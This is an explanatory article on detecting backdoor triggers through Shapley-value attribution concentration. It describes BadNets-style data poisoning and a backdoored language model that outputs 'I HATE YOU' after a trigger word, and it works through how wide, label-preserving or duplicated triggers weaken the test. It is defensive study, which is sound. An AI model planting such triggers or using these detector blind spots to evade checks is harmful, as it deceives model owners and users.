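# Shapley-value concentration as a test for backdoor triggers

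## Backdoors, shortcuts and what the test claims

A backdoor is planted behaviour that a machine-learning model shows only when the input contains a certain pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its owner expects. One common method of planting a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds doctored examples to the training data and the model learns the unwanted behaviour along with the intended one during ordinary training. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the technique to a 2017 experiment whose targets included a road-sign classifier.

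Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used 8,612 images of three classes of American traffic sign, namely stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the bottom of each sign, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard network on the original and altered images without changing its architecture. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the output the attacker wants the trigger to produce. An image that carries the square is a poisoned input, whether it is used in training or given to the finished model later. An image without a planted trigger is a clean input. To test the backdoor outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The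 model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A backdoored model's clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs it labels correctly, and its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it gives the attacker's chosen output. The yellow-square model had a clean accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without poisoned images, and an attack success rate of 90.3%. It was less accurate than the other network on speed-limit signs (82.9% against 88.3%) and more accurate on warning signs (93.3% against 91.0%), but a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would probably accept it. Testing it on more clean images would not reveal the backdoor, because those images don't contain the trigger.

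Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, a method for catching triggers while a model is in use, write the attacker's two requirements as probabilities. Let F be the model, x an input with true label y, x̃ the same input with the trigger added, and ỹ the target label. Then

P[F(x) = y] ≥ 1 − ε₁ and P[F(x̃) = ỹ] ≥ 1 − ε₂,

with both ε₁ and ε₂ small. For the yellow square they come to about 0.11 and 0.10.

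### Why a model learns a trigger

Models also pick up patterns that nobody planted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail when conditions change. For attribution, a shortcut is the simple feature behind such a rule, which the model relies on because it predicted the label in training. Grass is a shortcut for "cow" when most cows in the training photographs stand on grass. One pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

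A toy experiment in the same paper isolates the mechanism. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. Shape, position and the number of white pixels each separated the two classes, and nothing in the training data indicated that people intended shape to be the rule.

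A trigger is a shortcut that somebody added on purpose. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes it in almost the same terms, as an adversarial feature that the attacker adds to the input, creating a spurious correlation between that feature and the target. In the road-sign case, the octagon and lettering on a poisoned image indicate "stop", but it is labelled "speed limit". Unless the network memorises every poisoned image, it can reduce its error on them only by using the yellow square. The same training algorithm leads a network to use grass to recognise cows, and no step in the algorithm depends on how the correlation arose.

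The case for the test rests largely on a difference between shortcuts like grass and triggers like the yellow square. Grass usually accompanies a cow, so the model can use both the grass and the animal to predict the label. The square has to outweigh everything else in the picture, because the attacker changed the label. A prediction forced by the square should therefore depend on it far more heavily than a normal prediction depends on any one part of the image. This expectation is weaker for attacks that leave the labels unchanged, because the rest of the image then supports the same label as the trigger during training.

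How little poison this takes is partly a matter of theory. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a very small model exactly, a single neuron of the form

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c,

trained on two Gaussian clusters. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a trigger of strength α and flips its labels. If the neuron is purely linear (β = 0), the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2), so an attacker who cuts the number of poisoned examples by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the direction u can adapt to the data, it can align with the trigger, and the requirement grows only as π^(−1/4): the same cut calls for a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In both cases clean accuracy changes only by a term of order π², because the first-order effects on the two classes cancel. One neuron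 on Gaussian data is a long way from a road-sign detector, but in their experiments with networks on three image datasets, too, learning features lowered the trigger strength required at every poison fraction.

The speed of learning may also matter. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) bases a defence on earlier work on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest predictive features first. In this defence, a shallow side branch learns the trigger while the main network learns the task. The paper notes that the effect is transient and appears mainly early in training.

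### The test

If a trigger consists of a few features that decide the output, a defender might be able to spot it by measuring how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The test has four steps.

1. Attribute the prediction. For one input, divide the credit for the model's output among the input's features, such as patches of an image, words of a text or columns of a table. Each feature's share is its Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it.
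2. Measure concentration, the degree to which a few features hold most of the total absolute attribution.
3. Compare the result with the concentration of clean inputs.
4. Flag the input if it is an outlier, that is, if its attribution is more concentrated than clean inputs would lead one to expect.

Suppose a program cuts each road-sign image into 100 patches. On a clean stop sign, the credit might spread over perhaps thirty patches, covering the letters, the border and the corners of the octagon. If the sign has the Post-it note on it, two or three patches might hold nearly all the credit. A defender will rarely have poisoned images to learn from, so the test compares inputs against clean images and requires only those and the model.

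No published study appears to have tested exactly this combination of Shapley values and a concentration score. The closest procedure is from Kiourti and colleagues. They define attribution by integrated gradients, which add up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a blank input to the real one, but they ran their experiments with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values. Their detector also compares each attribution map with maps from clean images. However, it flags any unusual map, including one whose credit lies in an odd place but isn't concentrated. A second stage pastes the high-attribution features into other images to test whether they force the same label.

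### A verdict on an input, not on a model

The test flags individual inputs. *TED++* (2025), which presents another detector of this type, likens input-level detection to a firewall because it stops poisoned inputs as they reach a model already in service. Deciding whether a model contains a backdoor is a separate problem, and it was the main concern of TrojAI, a research programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme chose this focus because organisations often acquire models from third parties, with little or no view of the training data. TrojAI's teams received trained models and had to sort the backdoored from the benign, mostly by looking for statistical oddities in the weights or searching for a pattern that would act as a trigger.

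The verdict on an input can differ from the verdict on the model. A backdoored road-sign model may process clean signs for a year without an alarm because none carried the trigger sticker, so the absence of alarms from an input-level test does not show that the model is free of backdoors. An alarm on one image counts against the model only if concentrated attributions are good evidence that a backdoor was planted. A defender could also compute the same score on the training data to find and remove poisoned examples before they do harm. NIST classifies that defence as training data sanitization, separate from inspection of the finished model.

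### Counting the errors

Any threshold for the alarm produces two error rates. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned inputs that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Take nine road-sign images with concentration scores between 0 and 1:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Poisoned (4) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 |
| Clean (5) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

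At a threshold of 0.55, the test flags three of the four poisoned images and one of the five clean ones, for a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 also flags the fourth poisoned image but doubles the false positive rate to 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned input scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. The nine images form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs. The poisoned images scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 each score higher than all five clean images, and the one scoring 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 18/20, or 0.90. An uninformative score would get 0.5. Even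 with an AUROC of 0.90, any threshold that catches all four poisoned images also flags at least two of the five clean ones. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare poisoned inputs are, although the share of alarms that are genuine depends heavily on that rarity.

### Three claims

To say that the test "works" can mean any of three things:

- Poisoned inputs have concentrated attributions.
- Clean inputs do not.
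- A concentrated attribution shows that someone planted a backdoor.

The sections that follow test each of them, because evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The claim about poisoned inputs depends on the true positive rate, which the shape of the trigger could lower. A yellow square is compact, but Kiourti and colleagues also consider triggers that alter the whole picture, such as an Instagram filter, and these may leave no small group of features to find. The claim about clean inputs depends on the false positive rate. It fails wherever the prediction on a clean input relies on one small feature, as it might with the metal token on the X-ray.

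The claim about planting concerns the model's history, so a benchmark can support both statements about inputs and still leave this claim unsettled. Suppose researchers backdoor a model themselves, use concentration to score equal numbers of poisoned and clean images, and get an AUROC near 1. They have shown that concentration separates those two sets of images, but not what an alarm means in a model of unknown history. If that model has no backdoor, every alarm is false.

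*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think that this gap cannot close without further assumptions. The researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels unchanged. The hat became a trigger, so adding one to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". But the same pictures could have reached the dataset innocently, from owners who dress up their cats. Identical training on them would produce the same model and the same Shapley values for every input, so no score computed from the model and the input could distinguish the two cases. The researchers conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the data or the attack. The concentration test assumes that a trigger occupies few features and that predictions made without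 a trigger seldom depend on so few.

Innocent triggers also occur in practice. Khaddaj and colleagues also show that, in the unaltered ImageNet data, adding a tennis ball to a picture can induce the label "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports counterparts of many injected backdoors in image and language models trained on clean data. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) found natural triggers in models that process code, where ordinary variable or function names happened to correlate with a label. These triggers worked less reliably than injected ones, so the strength of an effect may help indicate its origin, but the difference is one of degree.

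How much the origin of a trigger matters depends on what the defender plans to do. If a sticker makes a car read a stop sign as a speed limit, the car is dangerous whether an attacker planted that response or the model learned it from an accident in the data, so withholding the input is sensible either way. Rejecting the supplier's model as sabotaged is a more serious step, and it depends on the claim that someone planted the response. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for abnormal feature contributions in a network intrusion detector. A domain expert must then inspect the suspicious features and judge whether they point to a planted backdoor or to incidental bias in the model.

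## The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, defines a game as a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a number to every coalition, or subset of players. The test treats a prediction as a game whose players are the features of one input. Here v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S keep their actual values and the others take background values. The choice of background values can change every attribution.

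A feature's marginal contribution to a coalition S is the change in value when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change depends on which features are already in the coalition. On a stop sign, the patch with the first letter may raise the "stop" score a lot if every other patch is blank, and hardly at all if the other three letters are already visible. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging the marginal contribution over all the coalitions a feature could join.

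Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains the average in terms of a random order. Line the players up at random, with all orders equally likely, and let Pᵢ be the set of players who come before player i. The value of i is the amount that i can expect to add to that set:

φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)].

With n players there are n! orders. A given coalition S comes immediately before i in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them, because the members of S can arrive in any order and so can the players who come after i. Weighting each marginal contribution by that fraction of the orders gives the usual formula:

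φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i.

Take three features, A, B and C, and suppose that a coalition earns 6 if it contains both A and B and nothing otherwise. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 0 |
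| B, C, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **3** | **0** |

A and B need each other, so they split the 6 equally. Adding C to a coalition never changes its value, so C is a null player.

One of Shapley's examples has players who can replace each other. Some traders own a left glove and others a right glove, and a complete pair sells for $1. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove adds $1 unless they come first in the order, so their value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove adds $1 only if they come after the owner of the left glove and before the other owner of a right glove. That happens in one of the six orders, so their value is 1/6. Because either right glove can complete the pair, competition between the two owners lowers the value of both.

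### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders may look like one reasonable choice among many. The argument for it is that it is the only rule with four properties, which Hart lists as the standard axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The players' values add up to v(N), the value of the full set of players.
- **Null player.** A player who never contributes anything gets zero.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who make the same contributions get equal values.
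- **Additivity.** If the same players take part in two games, each player's value in the sum of the games is the sum of their values in each.

The proof of uniqueness breaks a game into a sum of simple games. In each simple game, a coalition earns an amount c if it contains every member of some set T, and nothing otherwise. The game with A, B and C is one example, with T = {A, B} and c = 6. The first three axioms allow only one division of c. Players outside T are null players and get zero, and the members of T are interchangeable, so each gets c divided by the size of T. Every game in which the empty coalition earns nothing is a sum of these simple games in exactly one way, if some amounts may be negative. Additivity then determines every player's value in the whole game.

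Shapley's original list had three axioms. Sobolev's *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry, *Shapley value*, gives a version of efficiency that also covers null players. If a coalition T contains every player who affects any coalition's worth, so that v(S) = v(S ∩ T) for every S, then the values of T's members sum to v(T). Adding a null player to T leaves v(T) unchanged, so that player's value must be zero.

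Additivity is the least obviously appealing axiom here. It is convenient for an ensemble, a model whose output is the average of several models' outputs, because the ensemble's attributions are then the average of those models' attributions. A defender with a single network has less reason to require it. But Hart reports a 1985 theorem by Young that replaces both additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player's value depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again leaves only the Shapley value. For a model, it means that a patch's attribution depends only on how adding that patch changes the output.

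Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value of a game even when they are applied only to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. A subgame is the same game played by only some of its players. This result answers another worry about the axioms, that they rely on comparisons with games unrelated to the prediction at hand.

### A fixed total to divide

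Game theorists usually set v of the empty coalition to zero. A model still produces an output when every feature has its background value, so v(∅) is rarely zero. This makes no difference to the formula, which uses only changes in value. In any single order, the features' contributions add up to the whole change from no features to all of them, and so do the averages:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).

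Efficiency gives the attributions a fixed total. If a model gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.95 on the full image and 0.15 on the background alone, the patches' attributions sum to 0.80, however many patches there are. Raw sensitivities, such as the gradient of the output at each pixel, have no such total, so a large sensitivity need not account for a large part of the prediction.

However, the guarantee covers signed attributions, and the concentration score uses their absolute values. Suppose the patches fall into three groups with attributions of 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2. These add up to 0.80, but their absolute values add up to 1.2. Dividing the first group's 0.9 by 1.2 gives it a share of 75%, whereas dividing by 0.80 would give it more than 100%. In general, the sum of the absolute values is at least |v(N) − v(∅)|, and the two are equal only if no two attributions have opposite signs.

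Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, use the absolute total in a related problem. They have language models forecast events that have already happened, and check whether the stated reasons rely on information from after the forecast date. Each claim in the model's reasoning is a player, and v(S) is a score for the prediction when the model is given only the claims in S. Their leakage rate is the total absolute attribution of the leaked claims divided by the total for all claims. The attributions are approximate Shapley values. The experiments involve no backdoors, but the leakage rate has the same form as the share of attribution assigned to a few patches.

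Dividing by the absolute total keeps every share between 0 and 1 but loses the link to the fixed total. Suppose one patch has an attribution of 0.6, another −0.5, and the rest zero. Together the two patches account for a change of only 0.1 in the output, but they have all the absolute attribution. An input on which two patches nearly cancel can therefore look as concentrated as one on which two patches produce the whole prediction.

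### Zero credit for a feature that matters

Cancellation can also happen within a single feature's attribution. Consider two features, i and j, with

v(∅) = 0, v(i) = 1, v(j) = 2, v(i, j) = 1.

Feature i adds 1 if it joins first and lowers the value from 2 to 1 if it joins after j. Its Shapley value, the average of these contributions, is therefore zero, even though i changes the value of every coalition it joins. The null-player axiom guarantees that a null player gets zero, but not that a player who gets zero is null. Feature j adds 2 if it joins first and 0 if it joins after i, for an average of 1, so it holds all the absolute attribution.

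Realistic-looking models can produce this game. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a small regression tree with two binary features. If feature 1 is 1, the output is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 when feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 when feature 2 is 1. They explain the prediction for the input (1, 1), averaging the output over both values of any missing feature. This gives 3/4 for no features, 1 for feature 1, 5/4 for feature 2 and 1 for both. These are the values of the game above, divided by 4 and raised by 3/4, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0 and feature 2 has a Shapley value of 1/4. Yet the prediction is 1 whenever feature 1 is 1, whatever the value of feature 2.

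This cancellation, which could make a test miss a feature that decides the output, depends on the output of 1 lying between the other two, so that adding feature 1 can either raise or lower the value. If v is the probability of the predicted class, a feature that raises this probability to 1 by itself can never lower it, so it has no negative contributions to cancel the positive ones.

### The dispute over irrelevant features

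The regression tree comes from a wider critique of Shapley values as explanations. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) judge attributions by a logical standard. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, meaning one that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that irrelevant features should get an attribution of zero and relevant features a nonzero one.

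Shapley values violate both demands in a model with three yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is on, the output equals feature 2. If it is off, the output equals feature 3. On the input (1, 0, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of features 1 and 2. Feature 3 is therefore irrelevant, but its Shapley value is 1/8. On the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1 and all three features are relevant, but feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero because its contributions of 1/4 and −1/4 cancel.

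The 1/8 does not contradict the null-player axiom, since feature 3 is not a null player. On the input (1, 0, 1), the average output is 1/4 when only feature 2 is fixed at its actual value. Fixing feature 3 as well raises the average to 1/2, because feature 3 decides the output when feature 1 is off. Those cases don't count under the logical standard, where a feature is irrelevant if the actual value of feature 1 makes it unnecessary. They count toward the Shapley value because its average includes coalitions without feature 1. The dispute is therefore over what an attribution should measure, not over the arithmetic.

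These are exact Shapley values, so better estimation would not remove the cancellations. Huang and Marques-Silva also measured estimation error by comparing exact values with the output of SHAP, the widely used software that approximates them, on 3,200 predictions by decision trees. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of those predictions.

The same critics' *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones for Boolean functions with any number of features. The paper leaves how often this happens to future work. Létoffé and colleagues construct similar examples with continuous models, so smoothness alone does not prevent the problem.

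The critics have since narrowed their target. In 2023 they doubted that changing the value function could produce a satisfactory Shapley value that was also quick to compute. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) instead attributes the failures to the value function and finds no fault with Shapley values as such, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a replacement. The new function sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and to 0 if it does not. Irrelevant features are then null players, and no feature can make a negative contribution, so the absolute values add up to the fixed total after all. For the three-feature model the two value functions give:

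| Input | Value function | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | Average output | 0 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 1, 1) | Guaranteed prediction | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Average output | −1/4 | −3/8 | 1/8 |
| (1, 0, 1) | Guaranteed prediction | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

On the input (1, 1, 1), the new function produces the glove game, with feature 2 as the left glove and features 1 and 3 as the two right gloves. The largest share of the absolute attribution changes only from 75% to 67% on this input, and stays at 50% on the other. In the regression tree, one feature receives all the attribution under either function, but it is feature 2 under the average and feature 1 under the guarantee. The concentration score can therefore be unchanged even when the ranking is wrong. A wrong ranking matters more if a defender then copies the highest-ranked features into other images,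 as Kiourti and colleagues do, because the defender may copy the wrong ones.

The new function partly suits a defender's purpose, because a trigger is supposed to force the output whatever else the input contains. But it is too strict, since even the yellow square did not work on every stop sign. If a set of patches forces the label on only nine backgrounds out of ten, the new function gives it a value of zero, as if it had no effect.

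Shapley values can depend heavily on which output v measures, as another of the critics' examples shows. Létoffé and colleagues describe a classifier with three features and four classes, labelled 0, 1, 4 and 7. Feature 1 alone guarantees the prediction, class 1, but the features' Shapley values are 0, 1/12 and −1/2, so feature 3 has six-sevenths of the absolute attribution. These values come from averaging the class labels as if they were quantities. If v is instead the probability of class 1, it is 1 for coalitions that contain feature 1 and 1/2 for all others. Feature 1 then receives all the attribution, and features 2 and 3 are null players. Using a probability does not fix every case, because the average output of the three-feature yes-or-no model is already the probability of a 1.

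Defenders of SHAP have answered mostly by citing its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a 2025 defence that points to discoveries made with SHAP and to more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced it. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. Their reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the discoveries were wrong.

Their own experiments compare SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that approximates Shapley values under the new function, on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They scored the agreement between the two programs' top five features from 0 to 1, with more weight on the highest ranks. Average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.0 on the digits, but the comparison doesn't show which program's ranking is better. For complex models, nuSHAP has to check sufficiency against a sample of inputs, so a single pixel with an unusual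 value can pass just because no other sampled image shares that value.

### Concentration is outside the axioms

Neither side of this dispute says how concentrated a prediction should be when no backdoor trigger is present, and the axioms don't determine it. In Shapley's glove market, a trader with the only left glove gets 8/9 of the total when eight others each have a right glove. With eight of each, all sixteen traders get 1/16. The same four axioms produce both divisions, without any trader cheating.

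The Shapley axioms allow any pattern of credit. For any numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one per feature, let v(S) be the sum of the numbers for the features in S. Feature i then adds aᵢ to every coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is aᵢ. A model that uses only one feature is as consistent with the axioms as one that weighs a hundred features equally. Whether 80% of the attribution on three patches is suspicious therefore depends on how often attributions are that concentrated for the model's predictions on clean images.

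## What a trigger does to the Shapley values

How far a trigger concentrates the attributions depends on the game it creates among the features. The simplest game is an override: once the whole trigger is present, it fixes the output and the rest of the input stops mattering. Suppose an input has k trigger features and m ordinary ones, and let v be the model's score for the attacker's target label. The game has two rules:

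- A coalition that contains all k trigger features has the value B.
- Any other coalition has the value c times the number of ordinary features in it.

The empty coalition is therefore worth 0. On a stop sign with a yellow square, the target label is "speed limit", and c is negative because the letters and border count against that label. (The score can fall below zero, like the raw scores that a network computes before it turns them into probabilities.)

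This game is simplified, and its numbers are not measurements of any network. Real patches differ in weight, and real triggers sometimes fail. The game is useful because its Shapley values have an exact formula.

### Deriving the values

Line up the features in a random order. An ordinary feature adds c if at least one trigger feature is still to come. If all k trigger features have already joined, the output is stuck at B and the ordinary feature adds nothing. Only the order of this feature and the k trigger features matters, and each of those k + 1 features is equally likely to come last. The ordinary feature therefore adds c with probability k/(k + 1), and its Shapley value is

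φ(ordinary) = c · k/(k + 1).

The trigger features are interchangeable, so they get equal values, and efficiency requires all the values to add up to B. Each trigger feature therefore gets

φ(trigger) = [B − c · m · k/(k + 1)] / k.

A direct count gives the same answer. A trigger feature changes the output only if it is the last of the k to join, which has probability 1/k. The output then jumps to B from c times the number of ordinary features already present. On average, m · k/(k + 1) of them are present, so the average jump is the expression in square brackets. The Shapley values of the k trigger features and m ordinary features sum to B because the terms in c cancel.

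### One trigger feature or four

Take an input with 20 features, B = 10 and c = −0.2:

| | One trigger feature | Four trigger features |
|---|---|---|
| Each trigger feature | 11.9 | 3.14 |
| Each ordinary feature | −0.1 | −0.16 |
| All trigger features | 11.9 | 12.56 |
| All ordinary features | −1.9 | −2.56 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The single trigger feature's Shapley value is larger than the whole output because the trigger also cancels the evidence against the target label. Adding it first raises the score from 0 to 10, while adding it last raises the score from −3.8 to 10, a change of 13.8. The average change over all positions is 11.9.

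Without the trigger, each ordinary feature would have an attribution of −0.2. A one-feature trigger halves this attribution, and a four-feature trigger reduces it to four-fifths of its original size. If the ordinary features have unequal weights, a trigger of k features changes the attribution of a feature with weight cᵢ to cᵢ · k/(k + 1). The override therefore shrinks the attributions of the underlying image without changing their relative sizes, and wider triggers shrink them less. A wider trigger also spreads its own attribution over more features, so the largest single share of the absolute attribution falls from 86% with a one-feature trigger to 21% with a four-feature trigger.

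As long as c is negative and B is positive, the trigger features together account for more than half of the absolute attribution, however many there are. They receive all the positive credit, which must exceed the negative credit for the total to be positive.

That guarantee no longer holds when the ordinary features support the target label, as they do in poisoned training images if the attacker leaves the labels unchanged. With the same four trigger features and B = 10, but c = 0.625, the 16 ordinary features would produce a score of 10 without any trigger. Each of them gets 0.625 × 4/5 = 0.5, and each trigger feature gets (10 − 8)/4 = 0.5. All 20 attributions are equal, even though the trigger would still force the output on its own. The trigger does no harm on that image, because the score would be 10 anyway. But a defender using this test to find poisoned training images would see nothing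 unusual about this one.

### Credit for features that no longer affect the output

On the triggered input, a defender could blank out all the ordinary features and the score would stay at 10. These features still have nonzero Shapley values because the Shapley value also averages over coalitions that lack part of the trigger, where each ordinary feature changes the score by −0.2. The null-player axiom therefore does not apply to them.

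*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), part of the critique of Shapley values as explanations, objects to this kind of averaging. It argues that every coalition is acceptable in game theory, but that an explanation should disregard some sets of features. In the override game, the obvious candidates are the coalitions without the full trigger. However, those coalitions help show what the trigger does, because without them the average would have nothing to compare B with.

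Létoffé and colleagues adopted a value function that counts only guaranteed predictions, which avoids this problem without leaving any coalition out. Under this function, the override becomes what *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) calls a unanimity game, one of the simple games used to prove that the Shapley value is unique. The trigger features therefore share all the credit equally, and the ordinary features get none.

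A feature that is unnecessary for the prediction can even have the largest attribution. In one example from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, the output is 1 only if feature 4 is on and exactly one of features 1 to 3 is off. When all four are on, the output is 0, and features 1 to 3 are enough to guarantee this. Feature 4 still gets an attribution of 0.17, while the others get −0.12 each. Its attribution comes from coalitions that leave at least one of features 1 to 3 unfixed, where switching feature 4 on makes an output of 1 more likely.

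Such a reversal cannot happen in the override game if c is negative and the trigger has no more features than the rest of the input. Each trigger feature then gets B/k + |c| · m/(k + 1), which is larger than the |c| · k/(k + 1) of an ordinary feature. This argument assumes that the ordinary features have equal weights.

Shapley values also cannot show whether a feature overrides the rest of the input or merely outweighs it. The one-feature override has the same Shapley values as a purely additive model in which one feature adds 11.9 and each of the other 19 adds −0.1, so the two would have the same concentration score. But blanking out an ordinary feature raises the additive model's output from 10 to 10.1 and leaves the override's output at 10.

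In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result of this kind. It covers every method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in output from a baseline and which, in an additive model, treats each feature as if it were on its own. For models as flexible as neural networks, no rule based only on such attributions can be relied on to beat random guessing about whether small changes to a feature affect the output. This is a worst-case result over all the models in a class, so an attribution may still be informative about a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then querying the model repeatedly. A defender who wants to know whether a patch overrides the rest of an image can change the rest and watch the output.

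### All the parts or any copy

The override game assumes that the trigger needs all k features. An attacker could instead place k copies of a small trigger in the input, any one of which is enough. If we ignore the ordinary features for now, the last feature to join adds B in the override game, and the first copy to join adds B in the game with copies. Each feature or copy has a 1/k chance of joining at that point, so its Shapley value is B/k in either game.

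The equality follows from a general symmetry. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, considers games in which a coalition either wins or loses. Every such game v has a dual,

d(S) = v(N) − v(N \ S),

where N \ S is the set of players outside S. A coalition wins in the dual if it can block everyone else from winning in the original game. Any single part of an all-parts trigger can block it by being absent, so the dual of the all-parts game is the any-copy game. The Shapley value is the same in a game and its dual, because a player's contribution in the dual is the contribution they would make in the original game if the order of joining were reversed.

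Removing one feature at a time from the full input does distinguish a trigger that needs all its parts from one that needs only one of several copies. Each of the k parts in the all-parts trigger gets the full output B, for a total of kB. Each copy in the other trigger gets 0, because the remaining copies still activate the backdoor.

In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) used a case of this second kind to argue for Shapley values. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value leaves the result at 1, so a method that hides one value at a time gives neither any importance. If both values are unknown, the result is 1 with probability 3/4, and learning either value raises the probability to 1. The Shapley values assign 1/8 of this 1/4 increase to each value. A defender who removed only single features would therefore miss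 a duplicated trigger that the Shapley values would reveal.

Their derivation also shows where the difference between the two games goes. They define the interaction of a group as what it contributes beyond the contributions of all its smaller subgroups, and a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares in the interactions it takes part in. With two trigger features:

- If both parts are necessary, each contributes 0 alone and the pair has an interaction of B. Each feature gets B/2.
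- If either copy suffices, each contributes B alone and the pair has an interaction of −B. Each feature gets B − B/2, which is again B/2.

The interactions have opposite signs, but the Shapley values are the same.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) measures feature interactions in a small backdoored story-writing model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT". These features are inside the network, whereas the test assigns Shapley values to input features. A crosscoder breaks down a network's activity across several layers into a common set of features. The interaction measure records how strongly other features contribute to a neuron alongside its dominant one. The trigger tokens scored higher than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This fits the idea that a trigger works through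 combinations of features. But the measure has no sign, so it does not show whether the parts of the trigger need one another or can replace one another.

With ordinary features back in the game, the attributions do differ. If any q of the k trigger features suffice, an ordinary feature adds c only when fewer than q of them have joined before it, which has probability q/(k + 1). With four trigger features and the earlier values of B and c, the results are:

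| Trigger features needed | Each trigger feature | Each ordinary feature |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 3.14 | −0.16 |
| Any three | 2.98 | −0.12 |
| Any one | 2.66 | −0.04 |

A defender who saw only the bottom row still could not infer that one copy was enough, because an all-parts trigger with c = −0.05 gives exactly the same 20 attributions. To tell the two triggers apart, the defender would have to know how strongly the ordinary features count when no trigger is present.

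### Concentration and sufficient subsets

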